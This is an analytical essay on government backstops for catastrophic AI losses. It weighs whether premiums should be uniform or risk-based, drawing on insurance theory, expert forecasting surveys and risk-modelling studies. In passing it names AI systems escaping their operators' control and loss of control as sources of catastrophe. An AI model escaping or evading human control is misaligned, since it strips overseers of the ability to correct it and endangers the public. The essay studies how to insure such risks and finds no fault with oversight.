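# Deep uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk and the case for uniform insurance premiums

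## What would a public premium on catastrophic AI risk be, and why might it be the same for everyone?

A public premium on catastrophic AI risk is a charge that a government would collect from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In return, the government would promise to cover the largest losses those models might cause. This promise is a backstop, which applies only after private insurers and the industry have paid all they can bear. Such losses might come from an epidemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help, a long power grid failure, or a system that has escaped its operators' control. No AI system has yet caused a loss of that size, but legal scholars and insurance specialists have proposed several backstops since 2024. Anyone who designs one must decide whether a developer that looks careful should pay less than one that looks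 careless.

### Why a government would sell this cover

Private insurers do best with losses that are accidental, can be estimated in advance, and do not all happen at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes these among six criteria for insurability. The other three are a limit on the largest possible loss, a price that makes economic sense, and the absence of deliberate harm or moral hazard (the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss). Under this scheme, the AI risks that fall outside private insurance are those that strain the criteria of accident, independence or absence of intent. A frontier catastrophe could strain all three, because terrorists act on purpose and one flawed model can harm thousands of businesses on the same day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) traces over 80 percent of deployments to three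 model providers.

Suppose an insurer promises to pay $50 billion if an event with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance occurs. The average payout is $50 million a year. But the insurer must have the whole $50 billion available if the event happens, and if keeping that much capital ready costs 5 percent a year, holding it costs $2.5 billion a year, fifty times the average payout. A home insurer avoids this problem because the same capital backs many thousands of policies that rarely pay out together. A government doesn't need to hold the capital in advance because it can borrow or tax after the event.

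Another reason for the state to get involved is that it would pay anyway. Trout and colleagues describe the government as society's "de facto insurer of last resort", because no government can credibly promise to leave a stricken public or a critical industry without help. Developers therefore already get some free cover, and a premium would charge them for it.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the standard example of what happens when nobody has prepared. Trout and colleagues estimate the total economic loss at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion in lost property. Insurers then excluded terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms in their bank loans, so planes stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped. Congress then created a federal backstop for terrorism losses, which insurers pay nothing for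 in advance. Carpenter explains in AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the Treasury must recover much or all of what it spends through surcharges on later commercial premiums, as long as total insured losses stay below thresholds in the law. Trout and colleagues consider the program a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

They prefer the Price-Anderson Act, the American scheme for insuring nuclear power. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government guarantees the rest. The scheme has even earned the government a little money.

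The most explicit plan of this kind for AI also has three tiers. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, have the industry run a shared pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and use federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to cover rare, extreme events. The middle tier differs from Price-Anderson's, in which the nuclear industry helps pay for a very large accident. Stetler's pool covers smaller, recurring losses, which seems to leave taxpayers with more of the cost of a catastrophe. Stetler expects the structure to align developers' incentives with those of the businesses that use their models, and to turn safety practices into standards for insurance. A premium can have these effects only if it varies with safety. If it doesn't, they have to come from the eligibility criteria, which the plan does include and which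 would change over time.

Others have proposed similar designs. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes Price-Anderson as its model. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout argued that the government should be the insurer of last resort, citing the nuclear and terrorism programs. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he argued for compulsory insurance, partly because it stops the safest firms from dropping out and leaving the insurer with the riskier ones. His later *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) limits the requirement to insure to the few developers at the frontier and to named catastrophic harms, and would forbid them to meet it by insuring themselves.

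### Cover for frontier AI in late 2026

Trout and colleagues judge that most of insurers' exposure to AI risk now comes from ordinary policies that do not mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. A cyber or general liability policy, for example, may have to pay for what an AI agent does, although the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers have started to exclude AI risk from their policies, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes a wave of ready-made exclusion clauses. Trout also lists start-ups, including his own employer, that compete to help insurers price AI risk and to offer dedicated cover. They mostly serve businesses that build on AI or use it, and Trout and colleagues treat this market as a testing ground for the much harder job of covering model developers' extreme risks.

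AI developers can buy only a little insurance relative to the damage a catastrophe could cause. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though the figure was disputed. That would pay for 0.3 percent of the direct damage in the catastrophe that Trout and colleagues sketch, which is about $100 billion. Insurers limit cover partly because, as EconoFact notes, they have no reliable data on past incidents from which to predict future ones.

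Anthropic warned of the shortfall on October 26, 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company said that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies fill such filings with warnings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and the warnings in this one take up about 90 of roughly 300 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The passage is therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about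 insurance, because Anthropic buys insurance and has already run out of cover once, when its policies did not pay the whole of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

No government appears to have enacted a backstop for catastrophic AI losses. In the United States, the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found lawyers unsure whether the developer or the user would have to pay under that law, and liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. One would require developers to report incidents and submit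 to outside audits, which would give a regulator some of the information needed to compare developers. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Their plans, as described in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), cover independent testing and liability but do not mention insurance, and any bill is unlikely to become law while Trump can veto it.

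In September, Allen was still urging Congress to prepare a backstop modeled on Price-Anderson and to introduce it in stages. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reported in mid-2026 that Congress had yet to pass the bills renewing the older terrorism backstop, and that a federal backstop for cyberattacks was still only a proposal. So no statute specifies how a regulator should set a rate for AI.

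### From expected loss to a premium

An insurer builds a premium from two parts:

premium = expected loss + loading

The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The loading covers administrative costs, the cost of capital, and a margin in case the expected loss is underestimated.

Take a backstop that pays everything above $15 billion, and imagine that only two accidents are possible. One does $65 billion of damage and has a yearly chance of one in 1,000. The other does $515 billion and has a chance of one in 10,000. The government would owe $50 billion for the smaller accident and $500 billion for the larger, so its expected loss is

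(0.001 × $50 billion) + (0.0001 × $500 billion) = $50 million + $50 million = $100 million a year.

With a loading of 20 percent, the industry as a whole owes $120 million. The rarer accident accounts for half of that and is the least understood. If its true chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss rises to $550 million. Ten years without that accident would not show which figure was right, because such a stretch is very likely in either case.

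The regulator still has to divide the bill. Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and in a year A's models answer three trillion requests and B's answer one trillion. The number of requests is the exposure base, the quantity multiplied by a rate to give the premium. Suppose also that the regulator has some reason to think B's models are twice as dangerous per request.

| Rule | A pays | B pays |
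| --- | --- | --- |
| The same sum for each developer | $60 million | $60 million |
| The same rate, $30 million per trillion requests | $90 million | $30 million |
| Different rates, $24 million for A and $48 million for B | $72 million | $48 million |

Under a uniform, or flat, premium, every developer pays the same rate, as in the middle row, rather than the same sum. A differentiated premium varies with the risk that each developer is judged to pose, as in the last row. If the regulator is right about B, the uniform rate makes A pay $18 million too much and B $18 million too little. Insurers call such a transfer from safer to riskier customers a cross-subsidy. If the regulator is wrong about B and the two are equally dangerous per request, the differentiated premium makes B pay $18 million too much and A $18 million too little.

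A flat rate still involves a judgment about risk, because someone has to choose what it is charged on. If the regulator charged for computing power instead of requests, and B had used as much computing power as A, each would pay $60 million under the same flat rule. That choice would assume that danger grows with the scale of training, whereas charging by requests assumes that it grows with use.

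The $120 million in the table depends on the level of risk, which is how large the danger is overall, while the split depends on relative risk, which is how one developer's danger compares with the other's. If the overall danger were ten times greater, every figure in the table would be ten times larger, but A's share under each rule would not change. Two experts could disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance of a catastrophe and still agree that B is twice as dangerous as A.

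### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" only for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting, as a fire insurer counts burnt houses. He used "uncertainty" for chances that neither method can measure. Insurers base ordinary premiums on risk in Knight's sense.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why the difference matters to people making choices. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered a bet on red or a bet on black, many people choose red. Offered a bet on "red or yellow" or a bet on "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that the chance of black is below one third, and the second implies the same for yellow, but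 the two chances must add up to two thirds. These people are avoiding ambiguity, the state of not knowing the probabilities, even though doing so makes their choices inconsistent.

Deep uncertainty is more severe than the uncertainty in Ellsberg's urn problem, where everyone agrees that the urn holds 90 balls in three colors and what each bet pays. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation gave the usual definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Decision-makers face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. Catastrophic AI risk plausibly qualifies, because experts dispute how an AI model might cause mass harm as well as the odds that it will. Stetler argues that regulation, lawsuits and voluntary guidelines are too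 weak to handle problems including deep uncertainty, and proposes federal reinsurance as the better foundation. That may be a good reason to have a federal backstop, but it would still need a premium rate.

### The argument for a uniform rate

The case for charging every developer the same rate runs as follows.

1. No frontier model has caused a catastrophic loss, so there are no losses to learn from, either for the industry or for any one developer.
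2. The models that estimate the risk conflict, and experts have no agreed way of choosing among them.
3. A regulator therefore cannot justify any ranking of developers by risk.
4. A difference in rates that the regulator cannot justify is arbitrary.
5. The rate must therefore be uniform.

Step 1 is close to plain fact. Step 2 depends on how much estimates of the overall risk really differ, and on whether better evidence would bring them closer.

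The argument depends mostly on step 3. Steps 1 and 2 are mainly about the level of risk, while ranking developers requires only their relative risk, so the argument needs a further premise to link the two. One candidate is a principle from decision theory that someone who does not know the odds should treat all developers as equal. Whether ignorance has that consequence is a theoretical question, but there is also practical evidence. Other insurers have had to set rates with few past losses to go on, and if they justified charging different rates, then step 3 does not follow from step 1. Step 3 can also be tested directly by asking what evidence from audits, safety evaluations or incident records could show that one developer is riskier than another.

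Step 4 is a legal claim. In the United States, a developer could ask for arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a court decides whether an agency reasoned adequately from the record before it. The developer's possible grounds for a challenge, and the way courts have treated risk-based charges in other industries, will show how much justification a difference in premiums needs. A safe developer could also seek this review to challenge a flat rate, a possibility that step 4 does not address.

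Step 5 depends on the assumption that premiums should be uniform if differences between them can't be justified. That follows only if a flat rate needs less justification than differentiated rates. But under a flat rate, safer firms subsidize riskier ones, and firms have less reason to take care. The regulator would need to weigh these drawbacks against the harm of differentiating rates mistakenly. The step also depends on the assumption that the regulator must choose between a single rate and a full ranking. It could instead use a few broad risk classes, and some proposals would base the price on a survey of experts, an industry mutual or the market for catastrophe bonds.

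## How uncertain are estimates of the overall risk?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from below one in a thousand to above one in five. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because researchers have asked about different events, from an accident that kills 50 people to a disaster that kills 800 million, and over periods from five years to most of a century.

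### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest large survey, from May and June 2026. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Among other questions, it asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent.

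A second question concerned a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The forecasters answered it once for a world of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and once for a world of rapid progress by 2030, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances:

| Progress in AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
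| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says the two worlds differ by a factor of roughly five. That fits the later dates, but the factor by 2030 is more than twelve, and the next few years matter most to someone setting a premium now.

The experts' forecasts varied much less with the pace of AI progress for cybercrime, for which the FBI publishes yearly losses (nearly $21 billion in 2025). Their median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and about 50% more, $70 billion, with rapid progress. A record of past losses seems to keep forecasts from varying as widely. Catastrophes have no such record, so step 1 of the argument for a uniform rate is correct on that point.

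Neither of the institute's catastrophe questions quite matches what a backstop would cover. A transport accident with 50 deaths would count for the first but would probably cost far less than private insurers can pay. After a disaster that killed 800 million people, there might be no working government to pay claims. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the losses a backstop would cover. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, a method in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the 272 experts estimated the chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society within five years.

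On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level if nobody takes new precautions, and lower chances if governments and companies do. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The 95 percent confidence interval for that average runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, but individual experts' estimates could be much further apart.

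These figures are hard to reconcile with the institute's. Its experts thought that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about a 15 percent chance by 2031, which is lower than Saeri and colleagues' figure for a single category of risk, even though their threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. One reason may be that they also counted harms such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Another is that they reported means and the institute reported medians. If six experts say 0.1 percent and five say 10 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is 4.6 percent. An expected loss depends on the mean, so a regulator who multiplied a survey's median by the damage could set the premium far too low. Saeri and colleagues caution that their numbers summarize "expert belief rather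 than calibrated real-world frequencies".

### Whether debate brings experts together

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether experts and superforecasters would agree if they had time to argue. From June to October, 169 of them forecast threats to humanity, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, and they could earn money for succeeding. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few changed their minds and that the two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

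The gap may partly reflect who took part. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts also dropped out. Estimates also depend on the form of the question. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such numbers.

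For a 2023 follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports their forecasts of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. The concerned group's forecast was 20 percent, and the skeptical group's was 0.12 percent. Participants chosen this way don't represent the field, but their forecasts show that well-informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of more than 150.

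The two groups' forecasting records give a regulator little basis for siding with either one. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. They had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most and least worried participants also largely agreed in their shorter-run forecasts, so the next few years will do little to show who is right about the long term.

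The groups do seem closer on the pace of AI than they were in 2022. The 2026 survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that, within nine months, both had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Another 2026 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, found that their central forecasts for 2030 were statistically indistinguishable, though their written reasons still differed deeply. The panels and questions differ from those of 2022, so this is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. If people did, AI's progress was probably a bigger reason than the debates.

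### Calculating the risk step by step

Instead of asking experts for one overall number, a regulator could break a disaster into parts and ask about each. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of doing this at SaferAI, an AI safety organization. They begin with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, they then multiply four factors:

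expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten small businesses a year. They must get into the network, spread through it and lock the files. Their chances at these steps are 50, 40 and 50 percent, each assuming the previous step worked, so one attempt in ten succeeds. If each success does $200,000 of damage, the yearly total is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups, the attacks per group, the chance of success and the damage per success by half each, the total grows about fivefold, to $101 million.

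The SaferAI team first uses crime statistics and case studies to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from these ranges and multiplies them, which produces a spread of possible totals.

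*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. A language model, prompted to answer as five different experts, also supplied estimates for all nine scenarios.

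The human experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance of completing a step. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the AI system they had to imagine became more capable. This is partly because a 10 percent chance can rise at most tenfold, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Across the nine scenarios, the team found that all four factors contributed to the range of the total to a similar degree. To remove most of the uncertainty, a regulator would therefore have to improve several inputs at once, not only the counts of attackers.

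Estimates of the overall risk also depend on who supplies the inputs. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates implied an increase in total damage that was in places more than ten times as large as the language model's estimates implied. The simulated totals based on the human estimates also had a long upper tail, with at least three quarters of them falling below the mean. A premium has to cover the mean, and here a minority of very bad outcomes largely determined it.

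In two scenarios, the language model's answers oddly implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less damaging overall. The team traced this partly to the model's predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates. Even if the best guess stays the same, trimming a long upper tail lowers the mean and extending it raises the mean. An insurer that becomes less sure of the worst case should therefore usually expect to pay more in claims.

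Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Cybercrime is also the easy case, because years of attacks provide a starting point. They hope to extend the method to biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The small number of past biological attacks at least limits how high the starting estimate can be, but nearly every factor for loss of control would have to come from judgment.

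### Vague estimates and conflicting ones

Expert estimates of the yearly chance of a disaster can be vague, as when one expert gives a range of 0.01 to 1 percent, or they can conflict, as when one expert confidently says 0.01 percent and another confidently says 1 percent. A survey that publishes only a range can make the two cases look the same. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated them for forecasts of AI progress and found that each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation.

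Experts' ranges may understate how uncertain they should be. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to doubt it and give a wider range. In the ransomware study, some of the nine experts consistently gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, while others gave ranges that had almost no relation to that distance.

Insurers can allow for vagueness in the loading and reduce it as data comes in. Conflict between forecasts is harder to handle, because the regulator has to decide how much weight each side deserves. The simple average of the 2023 groups' forecasts, 20 percent and 0.12 percent, is about 10 percent. Their geometric mean, which gives the higher figure less influence, is about 1.5 percent. Choosing one of these ordinary averages over the other would change a premium more than sixfold, and the forecasts give the regulator no basis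 for the choice.

Step 2 of the argument therefore holds for the most extreme disasters, because the estimates conflict and there is no agreed way to choose among them. It is weaker for large cyberattacks, where the experts share a method and can see which of its inputs they disagree about. This uncertainty is about the overall level of risk, and it may not affect comparisons between developers.

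### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government have insurers estimate the cost of AI disasters that haven't happened. They modeled the proposal on an exercise in the federal terrorism insurance program, in which the Treasury describes an attack in detail each year and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer estimates its losses and how much of them it and the government would each bear. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. The estimated losses from one hypothetical attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion.

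The theory behind the proposal is in an earlier paper. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. In simplified form:

expected yearly loss = loss from observed kinds of event + loss from imagined kinds + loss from unimagined kinds

Each term is a yearly frequency multiplied by an average loss. An insurer that relies on past losses counts only the first term, which is zero for frontier AI. Writing scenarios moves events from the third term to the second, where underwriters can quantify them. The authors want the scenario writers to work independently of the underwriters. They also expect the exercise to calm some fears, because an alarming story may look much less likely once an underwriter assigns a probability to each part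 of it.

Insurers could learn a good deal about the size of losses from such an exercise. A week without hospital records costs about the same whether a human or an AI system caused the failure, and insurers already know how to estimate such costs. They might also discover how much silent cover they provide for AI risk. Trout and colleagues likewise recommend that governments commission AI disaster scenarios, possibly through the terrorism program. This would be cheap, since the whole program costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

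The exercise would reveal much less about how often disasters will happen. The Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. The 2025 paper would add that second question, but underwriters have no more experience of AI catastrophes than the experts who already disagree. Adding up scenarios also leaves out any that nobody thought of, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this deeper ambiguity. Even the estimates of size could mislead. As insurers exclude AI from their policies, the payouts they report will shrink while the damage stays the same, so an AI version would have to ask about uninsured losses as well. The exercise also wouldn't help to rank developers unless the scenarios distinguished between their models.

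### How quickly loss data would age

Insurers usually enter a new market by offering a little cover, collecting claims data and expanding as their estimates improve. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for frontier AI, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or about 500-fold in three years. The danger may not grow as fast, and they note that models have also become more accurate and better aligned with what people want. But a claim from three years ago would involve a very different product. In 2022 a typical AI incident was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

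The ransomware study's "state of the art" estimates, which cover attackers with the best available AI, were out of date within about six months. The SaferAI team based them on an AI system that could solve 55 percent of the problems in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, which was the best performance in October 2025. A leading model had managed 12.5 percent in May 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help.

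Insurers could learn little about the risk from a record without disasters. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is no higher than one in 1,000, an insurer would need about 3,000 years without a loss. Insurers of other rare events need less time because they pool data from many similar properties over many years. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and each replaces its models so often that last year's safe operation is at best indirect evidence about this year's risk.

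The cost of a given kind of damage changes more slowly than the technology that might cause it. A regulator would therefore learn a lot from a first catastrophe about what the next one might cost, but much less about how likely it is, because developers would by then be running different models with different safeguards.

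## Does not knowing the odds imply charging everyone the same?

The best theoretical argument for a uniform rate is symmetry. If a regulator knows nothing that distinguishes two developers, any reason for charging one more applies equally to the other, so both should pay the same rate. Credibility theory, which insurers use to decide how much a customer's own losses should affect its premium, seems to lead to the same result when nobody has had a loss. Both arguments work only if the regulator knows nothing about the developers except their losses.

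### Indifference between developers

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Under it, possibilities deserve equal probabilities when the evidence favors none of them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti later worked out a more exact condition, exchangeability. Developers are exchangeable for a regulator if swapping their names would change none of its probabilities. If they also have equal exposure, their expected losses must be the same, and so must their premiums.

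Developers can be exchangeable from a regulator's point of view even if their actual risks differ greatly. A regulator might be certain that one of five developers is ten times as dangerous as the others and still have to charge all five the same, because it can't tell which one. Critics of a flat rate therefore need to show more than that developers differ.

The symmetry breaks once the regulator knows of a relevant difference between two developers. Suppose A tests every new model for its usefulness in making weapons before releasing it, and B doesn't. Swapping the names would then change the regulator's forecast, unless it thinks such tests are as likely to increase the danger as to reduce it. The regulator doesn't need to know how much the tests help. If it thinks they probably help a little and almost certainly do no harm, B has the higher expected loss. Even weak evidence can therefore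 make the principle inapplicable, because the principle requires evidence that favors neither developer.

Keynes also saw that the principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the color of a book might give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each. But the same reasoning would also give one half to blue and one half to black, which is impossible because the three would add up to more than one. Similarly, a regulator that is indifferent between developers would charge each the same sum, while one that is indifferent between requests to a model would charge the same rate per request. In the earlier example, where A answers three times as many requests as B, charging per request halves B's bill from $60 million to $30 million. Not knowing the odds gives the regulator no reason to treat either method as the neutral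 one.

### What a clean record is worth

Credibility theory makes the argument from missing losses precise. The textbook chapter OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the basic formula:

rate = Z × the insured's own average loss + (1 − Z) × the average for its class

Z is the credibility weight, which runs from 0 to 1. In the standard version, which goes back to a 1967 paper by Hans Bühlmann,

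Z = n / (n + K), where K = expected process variance / variance of the true rates.

Here n is the number of years on record. The process variance measures how much one insured's losses vary from year to year by chance, and the variance of the true rates measures how much expected losses differ between insureds. When the process variance is large relative to the variance of the true rates, K is large and the record gets little weight. Bühlmann's formula gives the weight that minimizes the average squared error of the estimate.

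Suppose each developer has a constant yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and these chances average 1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. One developer could then easily be three times as dangerous as another. The variance of the true rates is 0.005², or 0.000025. An event with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), which averages 0.01 − (0.01² + 0.005²), or 0.009875, across developers. Dividing this average by the variance of the true rates gives a K of 395.

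After ten years without a loss, Z is 10/405, or about 2.5 percent. *A Graphical Illustration of Experience Rating Credibilities* presents the formula as a correction to the average, in which the new estimate is the average plus Z times the difference between the insured's record and the average. Ten clean years therefore reduce the estimated chance from 1 percent to 0.975 percent, and it would take 395 years for the record to receive half the weight.

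The weight stays small under other assumptions:

| Average yearly chance | Standard deviation between developers | K | Z after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 395 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1 point | 98 | 9.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 3,995 | 0.25% |

Even a catastrophe would not change the rate much. If a developer in the top row had caused one in its ten years, its estimated chance would rise to 1.22 percent, a quarter more than that of a developer with a clean record. In practice, investigators would learn far more from the accident's causes than from the fact that it happened.

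These figures also overstate how much weight loss records deserve, because the formula assumes that an insured's exposure to loss stays the same over time, whereas frontier developers keep replacing their models. Nobody has the data to estimate K for AI, so actuaries would have to choose it by judgment, as OpenActTexts notes they sometimes do.

With no loss information at all, Z is zero and every insured pays the average for its class. Premiums are then uniform within each class, but not necessarily across classes. Insurers normally sort customers by their traits before they look at anyone's record, so a new driver pays a rate that depends on age, car and address. Ohlsson, a researcher at Stockholm University and a Swedish insurance group, combined the two steps in motor insurance with models that start from differences estimated from other rating factors and then adjust them using credibility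 theory. A low Z shifts weight from the customer's record to its class rate.

A defender of the flat rate could reply, with some force, that insurers work out class rates from losses too. Insurers can apply the same formula to a whole class, which puts a class with little data close to the average of all classes. A class of "careful frontier developers" would have no losses, so its own record would justify almost no discount. A regulator therefore can't derive different rates from loss data, either for single developers or for groups. It would need other reasons to believe that a trait reduces risk, such as tests of the models or knowledge of how an attack works.

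### Level and relative risk

Suppose two developers with equal exposure must share a charge of $300 million, and the regulator has several models of the danger. In the most alarming model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent for A and 2 percent for B. In the calmest, it is 0.01 percent and 0.02 percent, and the rest fall in between. Because the models differ a hundredfold about the level of risk, the regulator can't know whether $300 million is far too much or far too little. But A's risk is half of B's in every model, so if the charge is split in proportion to risk, A owes $100 million and B owes $200 million.

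Models could plausibly agree in this way because many disputed quantities cancel out when two developers are compared. In SaferAI's formula for cyberattacks, if A's safeguards halve the chance that an attempt succeeds and the other three factors are the same for both developers, A has half of B's risk. The number of attackers and the damage per attack, which the experts in the ransomware study disputed most, would both cancel out.

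The ratio of A's risk to B's becomes uncertain when the danger has several sources. Suppose A's safeguards make its models half as useful to terrorists as B's, but A is just as likely as B to lose control of a system. If nearly all the danger comes from terrorists, A poses about half of B's risk and should be charged $100 million. If it comes from loss of control, the two pose equal risk and A should be charged $150 million. If the regulator charges A $125 million and B $175 million, each charge will be off by at most $25 million, whereas an equal split could be off by $50 million.

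An equal split does best if the models rank A and B in opposite orders. If A's risk is half of B's in one model and double in another, A's correct charge is either $100 million or $200 million, and charging $150 million minimizes the largest possible error.

| A's risk compared with B's | A's correct charge | Split with the smallest maximum error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half, on every model | $100 million | A $100 million, B $200 million |
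| Half or equal | $100 million or $150 million | A $125 million, B $175 million |
| Half or double | $100 million or $200 million | A $150 million, B $150 million |

The middle row assumes that overcharging and undercharging B are equally bad. A regulator might think it worse to impose an unjustified surcharge on B than to undercharge it. If it counts each dollar of unjustified surcharge double, the best split is about $133 million for A and $167 million for B. However heavily it weighs the surcharge, the best charge for A stays below $150 million, so a flat rate is best only if the regulator gives no weight to overcharging A. How far apart the charges can reasonably be also depends on how closely the regulator's safety scores track the true risk.

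The level of risk and relative risk are harder to separate when models differ on both. Suppose the regulator considers two models equally likely and charges according to the average of their expected losses. The calm model gives chances of 0.01 percent for A and 0.02 percent for B, while the alarming one gives 1 percent for each. The averages are 0.505 and 0.51 percent, so A pays about $149 million and B about $151 million. If instead the calm model gives both developers 0.01 percent and the alarming one gives A 1 percent and B 2 percent, A's premium falls to about $100 million. In both cases the alarming model practically determines the split, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from it. A regulator that charges by expected loss should therefore care most about which developer would be safer if the alarming model is right.

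### How underwriters price ambiguity

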